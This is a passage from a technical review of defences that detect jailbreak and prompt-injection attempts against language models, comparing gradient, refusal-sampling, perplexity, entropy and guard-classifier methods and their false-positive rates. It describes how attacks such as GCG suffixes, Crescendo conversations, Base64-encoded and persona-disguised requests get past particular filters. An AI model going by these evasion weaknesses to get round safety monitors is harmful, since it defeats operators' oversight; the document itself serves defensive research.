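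Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. They scored overlapping windows of user messages and kept the highest score. When the benign conversations were real, single-message windows best separated them from human-written attacks, because harmless messages in the same window pulled the gradient away from the reference, an effect similar to the dilution of perplexity. The AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.98 when the benign conversations were written by a model. A threshold set on the model-written conversations flagged over 90% of the real benign ones.

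Checking the gradient of one message at a time can miss attacks that are spread over several messages. Crescendo is an automated attack that works toward a harmful answer through a series of innocent-looking requests. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, when it examined one message at a time. GradSafe's AUROC was also near chance on the human-written attacks when Sheta and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-7B, so an operator cannot assume that the method will work on another model.

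### Gradient Cuff: refusals close to the prompt

A model that picks its words at random from its predicted probabilities may refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, build a detector on this variation. They define the refusal loss of a prompt as

$$\phi(x)=1-p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses. Nobody can read this probability off directly, so the detector generates $N$ replies and searches each for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If $Y_j$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

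$$f(x)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}Y_j$$

If the model refuses in seven of ten replies, $f$ is 0.3. The detector rejects every prompt with $f$ below 0.5 because the model refuses such prompts more often than not.

A good jailbreak passes this refusal check. But Hu, Chen and Ho observed that the refusal loss changes more steeply around malicious prompts than around benign ones. A jailbreak may work only in a narrow region, where a slight change to the input brings the refusals back. Slight changes to a request for a soup recipe should not cause refusals, so $f$ stays at 1. The detector therefore also estimates the slope of the refusal loss and rejects a prompt if the slope is too steep.

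Backpropagation, the usual way to compute a gradient, cannot provide this slope. It needs every step from input to output to change smoothly, but random word choice and a phrase search both jump from one result to another. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) classes the remedy as zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a gradient from the values of a function alone. The detector takes the embeddings of the prompt, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input, and adds the same small random vector to each. It does this for $P$ random vectors $u_i$ and compares the results with the original:

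$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(x\oplus\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding the vector to every token's embedding, and $\mu$ sets the size of the change (0.02 in the main tests). The score is the length of $g$. An operator can choose the threshold without examples of attacks by running the detector on benign prompts and picking a value that rejects less than a chosen share of them, such as 5%.

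The published thresholds can be converted into changes in the refusal rate. The embeddings of Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector has a length of about 64. The highest score that Hu, Chen and Ho report is 1,013. A switch from no refusals to all refusals on ten perturbed copies would produce that score if their program averages over the vectors, although their formula adds them up. In that case, the threshold of 429 for Llama-2-7B corresponds to a typical change of 42 percentage points in the refusal rate, and the threshold of 131 for Vicuna-7B to 13 points.

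Ten replies is a small sample for measuring a 13-point change in refusal rate. If Vicuna refused a prompt one time in ten regardless of which vector the detector added, two estimates of that rate from ten replies each would typically differ by about 13 points by chance. The slope check would then often reject prompts that the model occasionally refuses, even if there is no slope. This may still help to detect attacks, since a model should hardly ever refuse a harmless request. On Vicuna, adding the slope check raised the average refusal rate over six kinds of attack from 30% to 74%.

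The phrase search also counts a reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as a refusal, so a harmless prompt that becomes unintelligible after a small change could look like an attack.

The detector generates $N$ replies for the original prompt and $N$ for each of the $P$ perturbed versions, or at most $N(P+1)$ in total. With the main setting of $N=P=10$, this is 110 replies. A prompt that fails the refusal check needs only the first 10, but benign prompts normally pass that check, so they nearly always require all 110. Generating replies in parallel reduces the delay. On Llama-2-7B, 110 replies took 11 times as long as one, and the refusal check alone took 2.3 times as long as one. An operator with less compute does better to reduce $N$ than $P$. When Hu, Chen and Ho increased the total from 10 replies to 40, adding perturbed versions raised the detection rate by 14 points, while adding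 replies per version raised it by only 3.

Gradient Cuff needs no backward pass, but customers of an ordinary API cannot run it. It adds a random vector to the embeddings, and the result generally matches no sequence of tokens that a customer could type. Only the developer or someone hosting open weights can feed such an input to the model.

### SmoothLLM: changing characters in the prompt

A customer can still change the characters in a prompt. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that optimised suffixes are fragile. For some types of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%. A suffix found by search depends on its exact tokens, while a request for a soup recipe still works with typos.

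SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defender doesn't know where a suffix might be. They can be insertions, replacements at scattered positions, or the replacement of one continuous stretch. The target model answers every copy, and a program checks which answers comply with a harmful request. If more than half comply, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one that doesn't comply, so a successful defence usually ends in a refusal.

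The vote matters because a single copy may leave the suffix largely intact. The 76-character soup request, for example, has an invented suffix of 43 characters. If the suffix stops working once four of its characters change, and the defence replaces 10% of the prompt's characters, which is seven, there is a 65% chance that at least four of them fall within the suffix. With ten copies, the defence succeeds if at least five break the attack, and the chance of that is 90%. Robey and colleagues derive a general formula for this kind of calculation, under the same simplifying assumption that a suffix fails after a fixed number of changes.

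Measuring the text alone cannot show whether an attack would survive such changes. SmoothLLM also works with closed models, because it only needs to send text and receive text. But the behaviour it tests is specific to optimised strings. A few typing errors don't change the meaning of a role-play story, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes SmoothLLM's protection as moderate against attacks that rephrase the whole prompt.

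Hu, Chen and Ho measured the cost on Vicuna-7B with 110 copies, to match the budget of Gradient Cuff:

| Defence | Average time per prompt | Largest GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 s | 26.1 GB |
| Perplexity filter | 0.44 s | 26.1 GB |
| SmoothLLM | 4.24 s | 42.8 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.59 s | 42.4 GB |

SmoothLLM can run with far fewer copies, but even ten would mean generating ten replies for every prompt. Ordinary users also receive an answer to a damaged version of their question. In the same study, Vicuna correctly answered 49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with a perplexity filter and 30% with SmoothLLM, where guessing would score 25%. SmoothLLM's false positive rate, which was 0% on Vicuna, does not reflect this drop in accuracy because the model seldom refuses a garbled question and instead answers it worse. *Semantic Smoothing* proposes changes that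 keep the prompt's meaning to reduce this drop.

### SENTRY: uncertainty in the first ten tokens of the reply

If the start of one reply reveals an attack, there is no need to generate dozens. Safety training makes a model confident when it refuses, and ordinary questions lead to familiar answers. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) therefore expected a model to be less confident when an attack makes it answer against its training. Their detector, SENTRY, generates ten tokens and measures the model's confidence in them.

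Despite the word "entropy" in the title, the measurement is a weighted average of surprisals. If $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply to prompt $x$, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\big[-\ln p(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big]$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that matter more to the meaning. To find them, the program removes each token in turn and measures how much the average of the sentence's word vectors changes. In "I cannot help with that", removing "cannot" should matter more than removing "that". A score of 0.15 means that the model gave its own tokens a typical probability of 86%, and a score of 0.44 means 64%.

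Rubenbauer and colleagues used 50 benign prompts written by DeepSeek-V3, 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and disguised versions of those 50 requests. For most models, the disguise combined a persona, inserted colour words, references to a cipher and rules against refusing. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores in each class and the threshold (the third quartile of the benign scores).

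| Model | Benign | Threshold | Harmful, plain | Harmful, disguised | Disguised requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
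| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

Disguised requests stand out on six of the eight models. On Falcon3 they all failed, so there was no successful attack to detect. On Vicuna they succeeded but scored lower than benign prompts, which Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute to the model's weak safety training.

The threshold makes the false positive rate high by design, since a quarter of the benign prompts used to set it lie above it. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful attack with a precision of 0.72, which implies 19 false alarms among the 100 undisguised prompts. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard classifier, caught half of the attacks with about 4 false alarms. But it was given only the same ten tokens of each reply, and it needs much more text to work well.

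The threshold also transfers poorly. Rubenbauer and colleagues scored a larger set of prompts from a public collection of safety-related conversations on Llama 3 8B, treating those the model did not refuse as benign. The middle half of these scores averaged 0.24. They consider this close enough to the 0.15 for the 50 prompts, but it is above the threshold of 0.21, so SENTRY would probably flag more than half of the larger set. These prompts were harder than everyday traffic, but operators will probably need to set the threshold on their own users' messages.

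It is also unclear whether the score responds to harm or to the disguise. All the disguised prompts for a given model share the same wrapping, and Rubenbauer and colleagues report no test of harmless requests in that wrapping. On the DeepSeek model, the first and third quartiles of the attack scores are both 0.81, although the requests differ. The wrapping alone may determine how the reply begins, so a model given a harmless request amid the same colour codes might be just as uncertain.

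SENTRY adds little computation because the model has to generate the first ten tokens anyway, but the user has to wait for the check to finish. It requires the probabilities of those tokens, which some closed APIs, including OpenAI's, can return. A text statistic does not use the reply, so it cannot distinguish an attack that is working from one that the model is about to refuse. To make this distinction, SENTRY searches the first ten tokens for certain phrases, but ten may be too few, because some models begin with a phrase the attacker demanded and then refuse.

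### Guard classifiers: a second model that judges meaning

Unlike the methods so far, which infer harm from the target model's behaviour, a guard classifier learns to recognise it from labelled examples. Meta built the original Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on about 10,000 prompts and responses, using a list of harm categories. The guard reads a conversation and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". An operator can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as a score and choose the threshold.

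Llama Guard's extra training makes it raise fewer false alarms than ordinary Llama-2 but miss more unsafe prompts. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-2 to label the prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, it caught 82% of the unsafe ones, but about three quarters of the prompts it flagged were safe. Llama Guard caught 40% of the unsafe prompts, and about one quarter of those it flagged were safe.

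A guard can take its categories from a prompt instead of having them fixed during training. *Exstill* (2026), which compares several guards, puts the policy in the prompt for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. An operator can change such a policy by editing the text. A shop could in principle add a rule that its chatbot must not promise refunds, which no measure of perplexity or character frequency could enforce.

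A guard can judge a message's meaning only if it can read the message. In Hu, Chen and Ho's tests, Llama-2-7B with Llama Guard 2 in front of it refused only 4% of harmful requests written in Base64, although counting characters per token detects such requests almost without fail. Rubenbauer and colleagues also point out that a guard trained mostly on English data is limited in other languages, and that an attacker may be able to manipulate the guard with instructions in the text.

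The main drawback of a guard classifier is that it requires running a second model. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) measured a median time per request of 63 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 8B and 86 for Llama Guard 4 12B, with one request at a time. Another guard with 8 billion parameters took 243 milliseconds, so speed doesn't depend on size alone. *GLiGuard* (2026), a smaller design, reports up to 16.6 times lower latency than guards built on large language models. These guards are all faster than Gradient Cuff, which takes several seconds, but they have to stay in memory alongside the target model.

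A guard can also check answers, which may be easier to recognise as harmful than a disguised request. Normally it has to wait for the target model to write an answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) avoids the wait by having a separate draft model answer first. Llama Guard labels the drafts, and the combined labels determine whether the prompt reaches the target. One test used 20 drafts per prompt. The method assumes that attacks that work on the target also work on the draft model.

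### Adversarial Suffix Filtering: removing the suspicious part

A trained classifier can also detect an attack by its form. Earlier research had shown that a model can learn to write working adversarial suffixes. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) reasoned that these suffixes must therefore share patterns that another model can learn to recognise. Their filter uses such patterns to delete the suffix and pass on the rest of the prompt.

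A segmentation model first splits the prompt into roughly sentence-length pieces, without depending on punctuation. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that reads text in both directions, then labels each piece as benign or adversarial. The researchers trained it on 52,000 ordinary instructions and 419,429 suffixes from GCG and two related programs, with separate portions held back for validation and testing. The filter either deletes the flagged pieces or raises a warning. If it deletes them, a harmful request reaches the target model without the flagged text, and the model is supposed to refuse it.

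Khachaturov and Mullins attacked each target with 20 suffixes per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked:

| Target | Attack program | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | AmpleGCG-plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The abstract claims a reduction to below 4%, but the GPT-3.5 result contradicts this. In one failure, the filter removed the symbols but left two ordinary words of the suffix, which were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply. The filter removed 76.4% of suffixes completely and deleted the whole prompt in 2.9% of cases.

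The filter uses two rules to reduce false alarms. If BERT flags a single piece between two benign ones, the filter restores it, because real suffixes seldom work in the middle of ordinary text. It also restores any piece that consists only of the word "question" or "answer", which BERT evidently tends to flag. Khachaturov and Mullins say these rules lower the false positive rate, but they do not publish that rate with or without them. They report an F1 of 98.4% for individual pieces, which does not show how many benign prompts lose text.

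Khachaturov and Mullins measured whether models answer standard test questions less accurately with the filter in place. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy changed by 1% or less. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common-sense reasoning, it fell by 3.0% to 5.1%. They regard the changes as minimal and mostly within the noise. But accuracy fell in all four results on those two tests, which suggests that the filter sometimes deletes part of an ordinary question. A user might not notice, since the model still replies.

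The filter's two models have 387 million parameters in total and need 1.7 GB of GPU memory. The filter requires no access to the target model, so it can screen inputs to a closed API. Unlike a perplexity threshold, it can learn patterns that are typical of suffixes but rare in other improbable text, such as part numbers. That advantage depends on its training examples. The benign examples were all Alpaca instructions, and Khachaturov and Mullins expect false alarms where users write in unconventional ways. The adversarial examples were all optimised suffixes, so the filter may miss a jailbreak written by a person.

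## How often ordinary inputs are flagged, and why

Most services receive far more benign prompts than attacks, so even a low false positive rate can affect many users. The most direct measurement of perplexity filters on everyday requests still dates from 2023. Jain and colleagues counted how many prompts each of their two filters flagged in AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions that researchers use to compare assistants.

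| Model that scored the prompts | Flagged by whole-prompt perplexity | Flagged by 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco-7B | 5.71% | 16.15% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

On average across the five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. All five models scored the same instructions, so only the models and their thresholds account for this range. On ChatGLM and MPT, the windowed filter flagged fewer prompts than the whole-prompt filter. This can happen because each filter has its own threshold, and one odd window in the data used to set the threshold makes the windowed filter less strict for every prompt.

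Jain and colleagues call it "untenable" for a filter to block one benign query in ten. They think perplexity is more useful for triggering other defences or finding malicious users.

The rates are high partly because the thresholds were set on AdvBench's harmful English requests, not on benign traffic. If a threshold is the highest of $n$ scores, a new prompt of the same kind exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$, since each of the $n+1$ prompts is equally likely to score highest. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the false positive rate would be about 0.2%. The measured average of 6.3% is more than thirty times that, so AlpacaEval prompts must differ greatly from AdvBench requests in perplexity, even though both are sets of instructions.

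Some detectors flag few AlpacaEval prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guards for encrypted requests, Llama Guard flagged 11 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts (1.37%) and GradSafe flagged one. Both check for harmful content, which ordinary instructions seldom contain, even when they are oddly worded.

### Very short messages

Character entropy and characters per token can both cause very short ordinary inputs to be flagged. The word "yes" has three different letters, so its character entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, which is also the maximum for binary text with spaces. A minimum entropy threshold high enough to catch all such binary text would therefore also flag "yes", along with "no" and "ok", which have 1 bit each. If "no" is one token, it has 2 characters per token, and a lone "4" has 1. Both are below the thresholds of 2.69 to 2.92 that Zychlinski and Kainan chose.

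Perplexity varies most on short messages. Alon and Kamfonas found that it was higher for single words and short phrases in conversations, particularly those with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. They note that the one-word messages GPT-2 could not score make sense only as replies to earlier messages.

A defender could therefore score each message together with the conversation before it, since "yes" is easy to predict after a yes-or-no question, but this takes more computation. Exempting short messages is simpler. NVIDIA's software, for example, checks the two ends of a prompt only if the prompt has more than 20 words. But such an exemption also lets some attacks through. That check would skip the soup request with its invented suffix, which has 13 words when split at the spaces.

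### Code, mathematics and random strings

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. It warns that there may be no single threshold or window length that suits prompts on all topics.

Programmers choose names freely, so a model cannot easily predict a variable called `xs` the first time it appears. Brackets and operators also raise the character entropy and the symbol ratio, as the earlier line of Python showed. The effect on characters per token depends on the tokenizer. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers on samples of 100 natural languages and 20 programming languages. On code, GPT-2's tokenizer encoded 29% to 51% fewer bytes per token than recent ones, while the tokenizers of Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss were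 almost identical on this measure. A characters-per-token threshold that works for code on one of these three models may therefore work on the other two, but probably not with GPT-2's tokenizer.

Mathematical notation affects the character statistics even more. The formula `\int_0^1 x^2 dx = 1/3` has 6 symbols among its 21 characters, a ratio of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the invented suffix. If each symbol, number and short name is one token, the formula has 14 tokens and 1.5 characters per token, well inside the range that the filter treats as encoded text.

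File hashes, order numbers and access keys have high perplexity for a reason that no better model can remove. A hash in hexadecimal notation uses 16 characters, each practically as likely as any other, so even a perfect model could give each character a probability of only 1/16. If the tokenizer puts $k$ characters in each token, the perplexity is at least about $16^k$. The same reasoning applies to other random strings:

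| Random string | 1 character per token | 2 characters per token | 3 characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal digits | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hexadecimal | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Base64 | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |

For comparison, Alon and Kamfonas tested perplexity thresholds of 400 and 1,000, and NVIDIA uses 1,845.65. At two characters per token, a 40-character hash takes 20 tokens, as many as a typical GCG suffix, so checking perplexity in windows flags either one in a long message. Character entropy is less sensitive to hashes, because a string with only 16 different characters cannot exceed 4 bits, which is below the 4.08 bits of the line of Python.

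### Pasted logs and encoded files

A server log repeats the same phrases on every line, so they soon become predictable, and the perplexity of the whole log may be moderate. The windowed score can still be high where a new identifier appears. The timestamps alone lower the characters per token. If a tokenizer groups at most three digits, "2026-10-07T08:14:33Z" takes 13 tokens for 20 characters, or 1.5 per token. This timestamp also meets every condition of ZeroClaw's rule for suspicious words, so the rule would block a message that ends with it.

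Tables of figures have similarly short tokens. Their entropy is at most 3.7 bits per character, because they use only ten digits, a decimal point, a space and a line break. A filter with a low minimum entropy would pass them but might flag a short extract of mostly dashes or zeros.

Email attachments, security certificates and small images inside web pages are often encoded in Base64. A characters-per-token filter correctly flags them as encoded, but for an operator looking for attacks this is a false alarm. No threshold can separate a harmless Base64 file from a harmful request in Base64, because the encoding gives both short tokens. The operator could instead decode the text and judge the result, which works for standard encodings but not for a cipher the software does not recognise.

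### Rare languages and misspellings

Developers usually build a tokenizer from the same text they train the model on. As *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains, a language that is rare in that text is split into more and shorter tokens. Gubler measured this effect for Hindi. GPT-2's tokenizer uses about 7.5 tokens per Hindi word and covers 1.7 bytes per token, while a single Hindi letter takes three bytes. Gemma 3's tokenizer covers 9.3 bytes per token, or at least 3.1 characters. Zychlinski and Kainan's threshold for Gemma 3 was 2.81 characters per token, so some ordinary Hindi prompts probably fall below it, even though this tokenizer handles Hindi much better.

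Languages written in the Latin alphabet can have the same problem. Czech and Polish words take 2.2 to 3.7 tokens in Gubler's comparison, depending on the tokenizer. If a word and the space after it have about seven characters, this works out to 1.9 to 3.2 characters per token, a range that includes all four thresholds. The GPT-2 check for other scripts does not help with these languages.

The effect on perplexity is harder to predict, because perplexity depends on the number of tokens as well as on how surprising the text is. Suppose a model assigns a foreign word a total surprisal of 15 nats. If the tokenizer splits the word into two tokens, their average surprisal is 7.5 and the perplexity is about 1,800. If it splits the word into 7.5 tokens on average, the perplexity is about 7. A perplexity filter can therefore flag improbable text that is split into a few tokens but miss it when it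 is split into many, so a defender has to measure the false positive rate separately for each language.

No published study seems to report how often a perplexity filter for adversarial inputs flags ordinary text in other languages, and NVIDIA's warning about them gives no numbers. Some evidence comes from the related task of recognising text written by a language model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that competing detectors largely fail on Chinese, Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic text, and on Czech and Polish. Its own detector compares the perplexity of a text with that of a shuffled copy, and had a false positive rate near zero across 18 languages. The comparison may work because an unfamiliar language affects both perplexities. The study did not test whether the comparison would also separate adversarial suffixes from ordinary text.

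Misspellings cause false flags on a smaller scale. The tokenizer may have one token for "soup" but split "soop" into two fragments, both unlikely in that position. In an eight-token request with an average surprisal of 3.5, replacing four of the tokens with misspelled ones with a surprisal of 10 would raise the perplexity from 33 to about 850. In a 100-token message with an average surprisal of 3, the same change would raise it only from 20 to 27. Poor spelling therefore matters most in short requests and in windows, where there is little correct text to offset it. It barely changes the character entropy.

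### Records, markup and commands in agent traffic

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search email or change a booking. It reads what those tools return, where an attacker may have planted instructions (indirect prompt injection). Many services therefore screen tool outputs, which often consist of field names and values rather than sentences.

The recent measurements on such traffic are of trained classifiers and pattern matchers, not perplexity filters, but they still show that the form of a harmless input can strongly affect a detector. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 classifiers on tool outputs from two simulated environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls without any attack, so every output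 was benign. False positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%.

| Detector | READMEs, emails and web pages | AgentDojo outputs | τ-bench outputs | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 59.8% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

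A detector's flag rate on prose did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% to 67% of tool outputs. Rates on the two kinds of tool output were more closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across detectors. PIGuard scored a record containing the single message "Password updated." as almost certainly an attack.

Liu traced some of the false positives to formatting. When he removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught almost the same share of attacks. Removing markup such as links and tables from README files, the introductory pages of software projects, lowered its false positive rate on those files from 24.6% to 5.6%. Field names, quotation marks and brackets also affect the symbol ratio and characters per token, so the same cleaning may help statistical filters. Both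 environments are simulations with tidy records, and Liu expects absolute rates to differ in real use.

Harmless text about computers may also share vocabulary with attacks. *SkillGate* (2026) ran two pattern-matching scanners on 1,500 benign skill files, which tell coding agents how to do particular tasks. One scanner flagged 50.4% and the other 17.4%, because ordinary documentation often mentions security. The combined defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flagged 5.7% of benign retrieved texts, mostly those worded like instructions, such as documentation of system commands.

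A stricter threshold is not always a good way to reduce false alarms. *DriftNet* (2026), which detects attacks from the sequence of an agent's actions, raised 14 false alarms in its test, 12 of them on coding and web tasks. The causes included routine security patches, cleanup commands and visits to unfamiliar websites. The detector gave 12 of the 14 a probability of attack above 0.99, so a threshold high enough to remove those 12 would probably have missed many attacks.

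### From the false positive rate to precision

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 0.1% are adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95%. It catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks. How many of its alarms are real depends on what it does with the 999,000 benign prompts. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are adversarial, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

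| False positive rate | Benign prompts flagged | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | 88,911 | 950 | 1.1% |
| 6.3% | 62,937 | 950 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 950 | 90.5% |

At the windowed filter's average false positive rate on AlpacaEval, about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Even at 1%, a rate that Shi and colleagues describe as high, more than nine alarms in ten would be false. Catching all 1,000 attacks at that 1% rate would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.095%.

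Precision also depends on how common attacks are, which an operator may not know. At a false positive rate of 1%, precision would be 49% if 1% of prompts were adversarial, but about 0.1% if only one in 100,000 were.

At 30 seconds each, the 10,940 alarms at a false positive rate of 1% would take people about 91 hours to review. Alon and Kamfonas mention the risk of alarm fatigue, in which people who see mostly false alarms stop taking them seriously. Reviewers might then overlook some of the 950 real attacks.

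### Many windows in one prompt

The earlier example of a sliding characters-per-token filter, in which about 500 windows turned an error rate of 0.1% into one of 39%, follows from a general formula. If each ordinary window has a probability $p$ of triggering the filter, and the $n$ windows in a prompt are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ still at 0.1%, a prompt of 10 windows has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 100 windows has a 9.5% chance. A perplexity filter that uses consecutive windows of 10 tokens splits a text of 5,000 tokens, such as a long contract, into 500 windows. To keep the false positive rate for such prompts at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

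Even windows that do not overlap are not independent, because unusual text tends to come in blocks. If false alarms always came in groups of five neighbouring windows, the average number of flagged windows would stay the same, but fewer prompts would contain them. In the example with 500 windows, about 10% of prompts would have a false alarm instead of 39%. The size of this effect depends on the documents, so an operator has to measure the false alarm rate on whole prompts.

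False alarms also accumulate when an agent reads several tool outputs. The AgentDojo tasks in Liu's tests had 3.5 outputs on average. If PIGuard's errors were independent, its rate of 29.5% per output would affect about 70% of tasks with that many outputs, but the actual figure was 59.8%. The difference suggests that errors are concentrated in certain tasks, though unequal numbers of outputs may explain part of it. A service that stops a task at the first alarm would stop more than half of these tasks.

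### Setting and maintaining a threshold

The most direct remedy is to score benign prompts from the service's own traffic and pick a threshold that only the desired share exceeds. This corrects the mismatch between AdvBench and AlpacaEval, but estimating a low false-positive rate requires a large sample. If the target is 0.1%, only one prompt in a sample of 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and only ten in a sample of 10,000. If none of $n$ benign prompts is flagged, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

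This uncertainty also affects published results. Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on benign emails and reported false positive rates of 0% and 0.562%, among others. One false alarm in 178 emails would give the second rate. If the set was that small, the true rate behind a 0% result could be as high as 1.7%.

An operator's own traffic may also contain attacks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages are adversarial and all 10 have very high scores. If the operator treats the whole sample as benign and lets 0.1% of it exceed the threshold, the threshold will be about as high as the attacks' scores and may miss some attacks. Someone therefore has to read the highest-scoring messages before the threshold is set, which takes work and raises privacy questions.

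Separate thresholds for each language or type of content can even out the false positive rates. Shi and colleagues' warning about code, web addresses and mathematics supports this, and Liu found that labeling τ-bench outputs as tool results reduced one detector's false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. But the service first has to identify the language or type, which is difficult for mixed messages, and rare languages provide the fewest prompts for setting a threshold. If a language needs a higher perplexity threshold, an attacker can also write the request in that language to get the more lenient rule.

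A detector can use prompt length as a second feature, as Alon and Kamfonas's classifier does, or to set the threshold. For windowed scores, raising the threshold with the number of windows can keep the false positive rate constant across prompts of different lengths. However, a suffix must then be more unusual to be flagged in a long document than in a short request.

A threshold also becomes outdated when the traffic changes. A service that starts attracting programmers will receive more code, and a new tool may return results in a different format. Changing an agent's model can also change its detector's false positive rate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false positive rate was originally measured on sessions in which an attack had failed, not on ordinary use. In a later test on benign tasks with 13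 models, the detector raised an alarm exactly when the agent recalled stored facts before sending an email. Some models did this routinely, so the false positive rate depended on the model.

Operators can watch for such changes by tracking the share of prompts that the detector flags. In the example with a million prompts and a false positive rate of 1%, this share is about 1.1%. A rise to 2% could come from new kinds of benign traffic or from a wave of attacks, and operators have to inspect the flagged prompts to tell which. A system that automatically raised its threshold whenever it flagged more prompts would become more lenient during an attack.

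### Who bears the errors

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose that 95% of a hypothetical service's prompts are in English, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are in other languages, with a rate of 10.5%. The overall rate is 1%, but people writing in other languages receive more than half of the false alarms. The mechanisms above suggest that programmers, scientists, people with dyslexia and anyone who works with long documents are also wrongly flagged more often than average.

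The effect of a false alarm on these users depends on how the service responds. A person whose chat message is blocked can usually rephrase it, but a programmer cannot rephrase an error log without losing the information in it. The user of an agent may see only that a task failed, because the flagged text came from a tool. If the alarm leads to a second check, most benign users may notice only a short delay. If it counts towards suspending an account, these users are at risk each time they write in their own language or paste their work.

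## Whether an attack has to look unusual

A carefully chosen threshold limits false alarms, but it catches attacks only if they score higher than ordinary prompts. The suffixes that GCG normally produces do score higher. Many other attacks do not, and an attacker who knows about the filter may be able to produce optimised suffixes that do not either.

### Jailbreaks written by people

Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. With so few prompts, its true detection rate could be as high as 12%, with 95% confidence. Its training data included only a few dozen human-written jailbreaks, among some 122,000 benign prompts with similar lengths and perplexities. Flagging every prompt in that range would have caused far more false alarms than detections.

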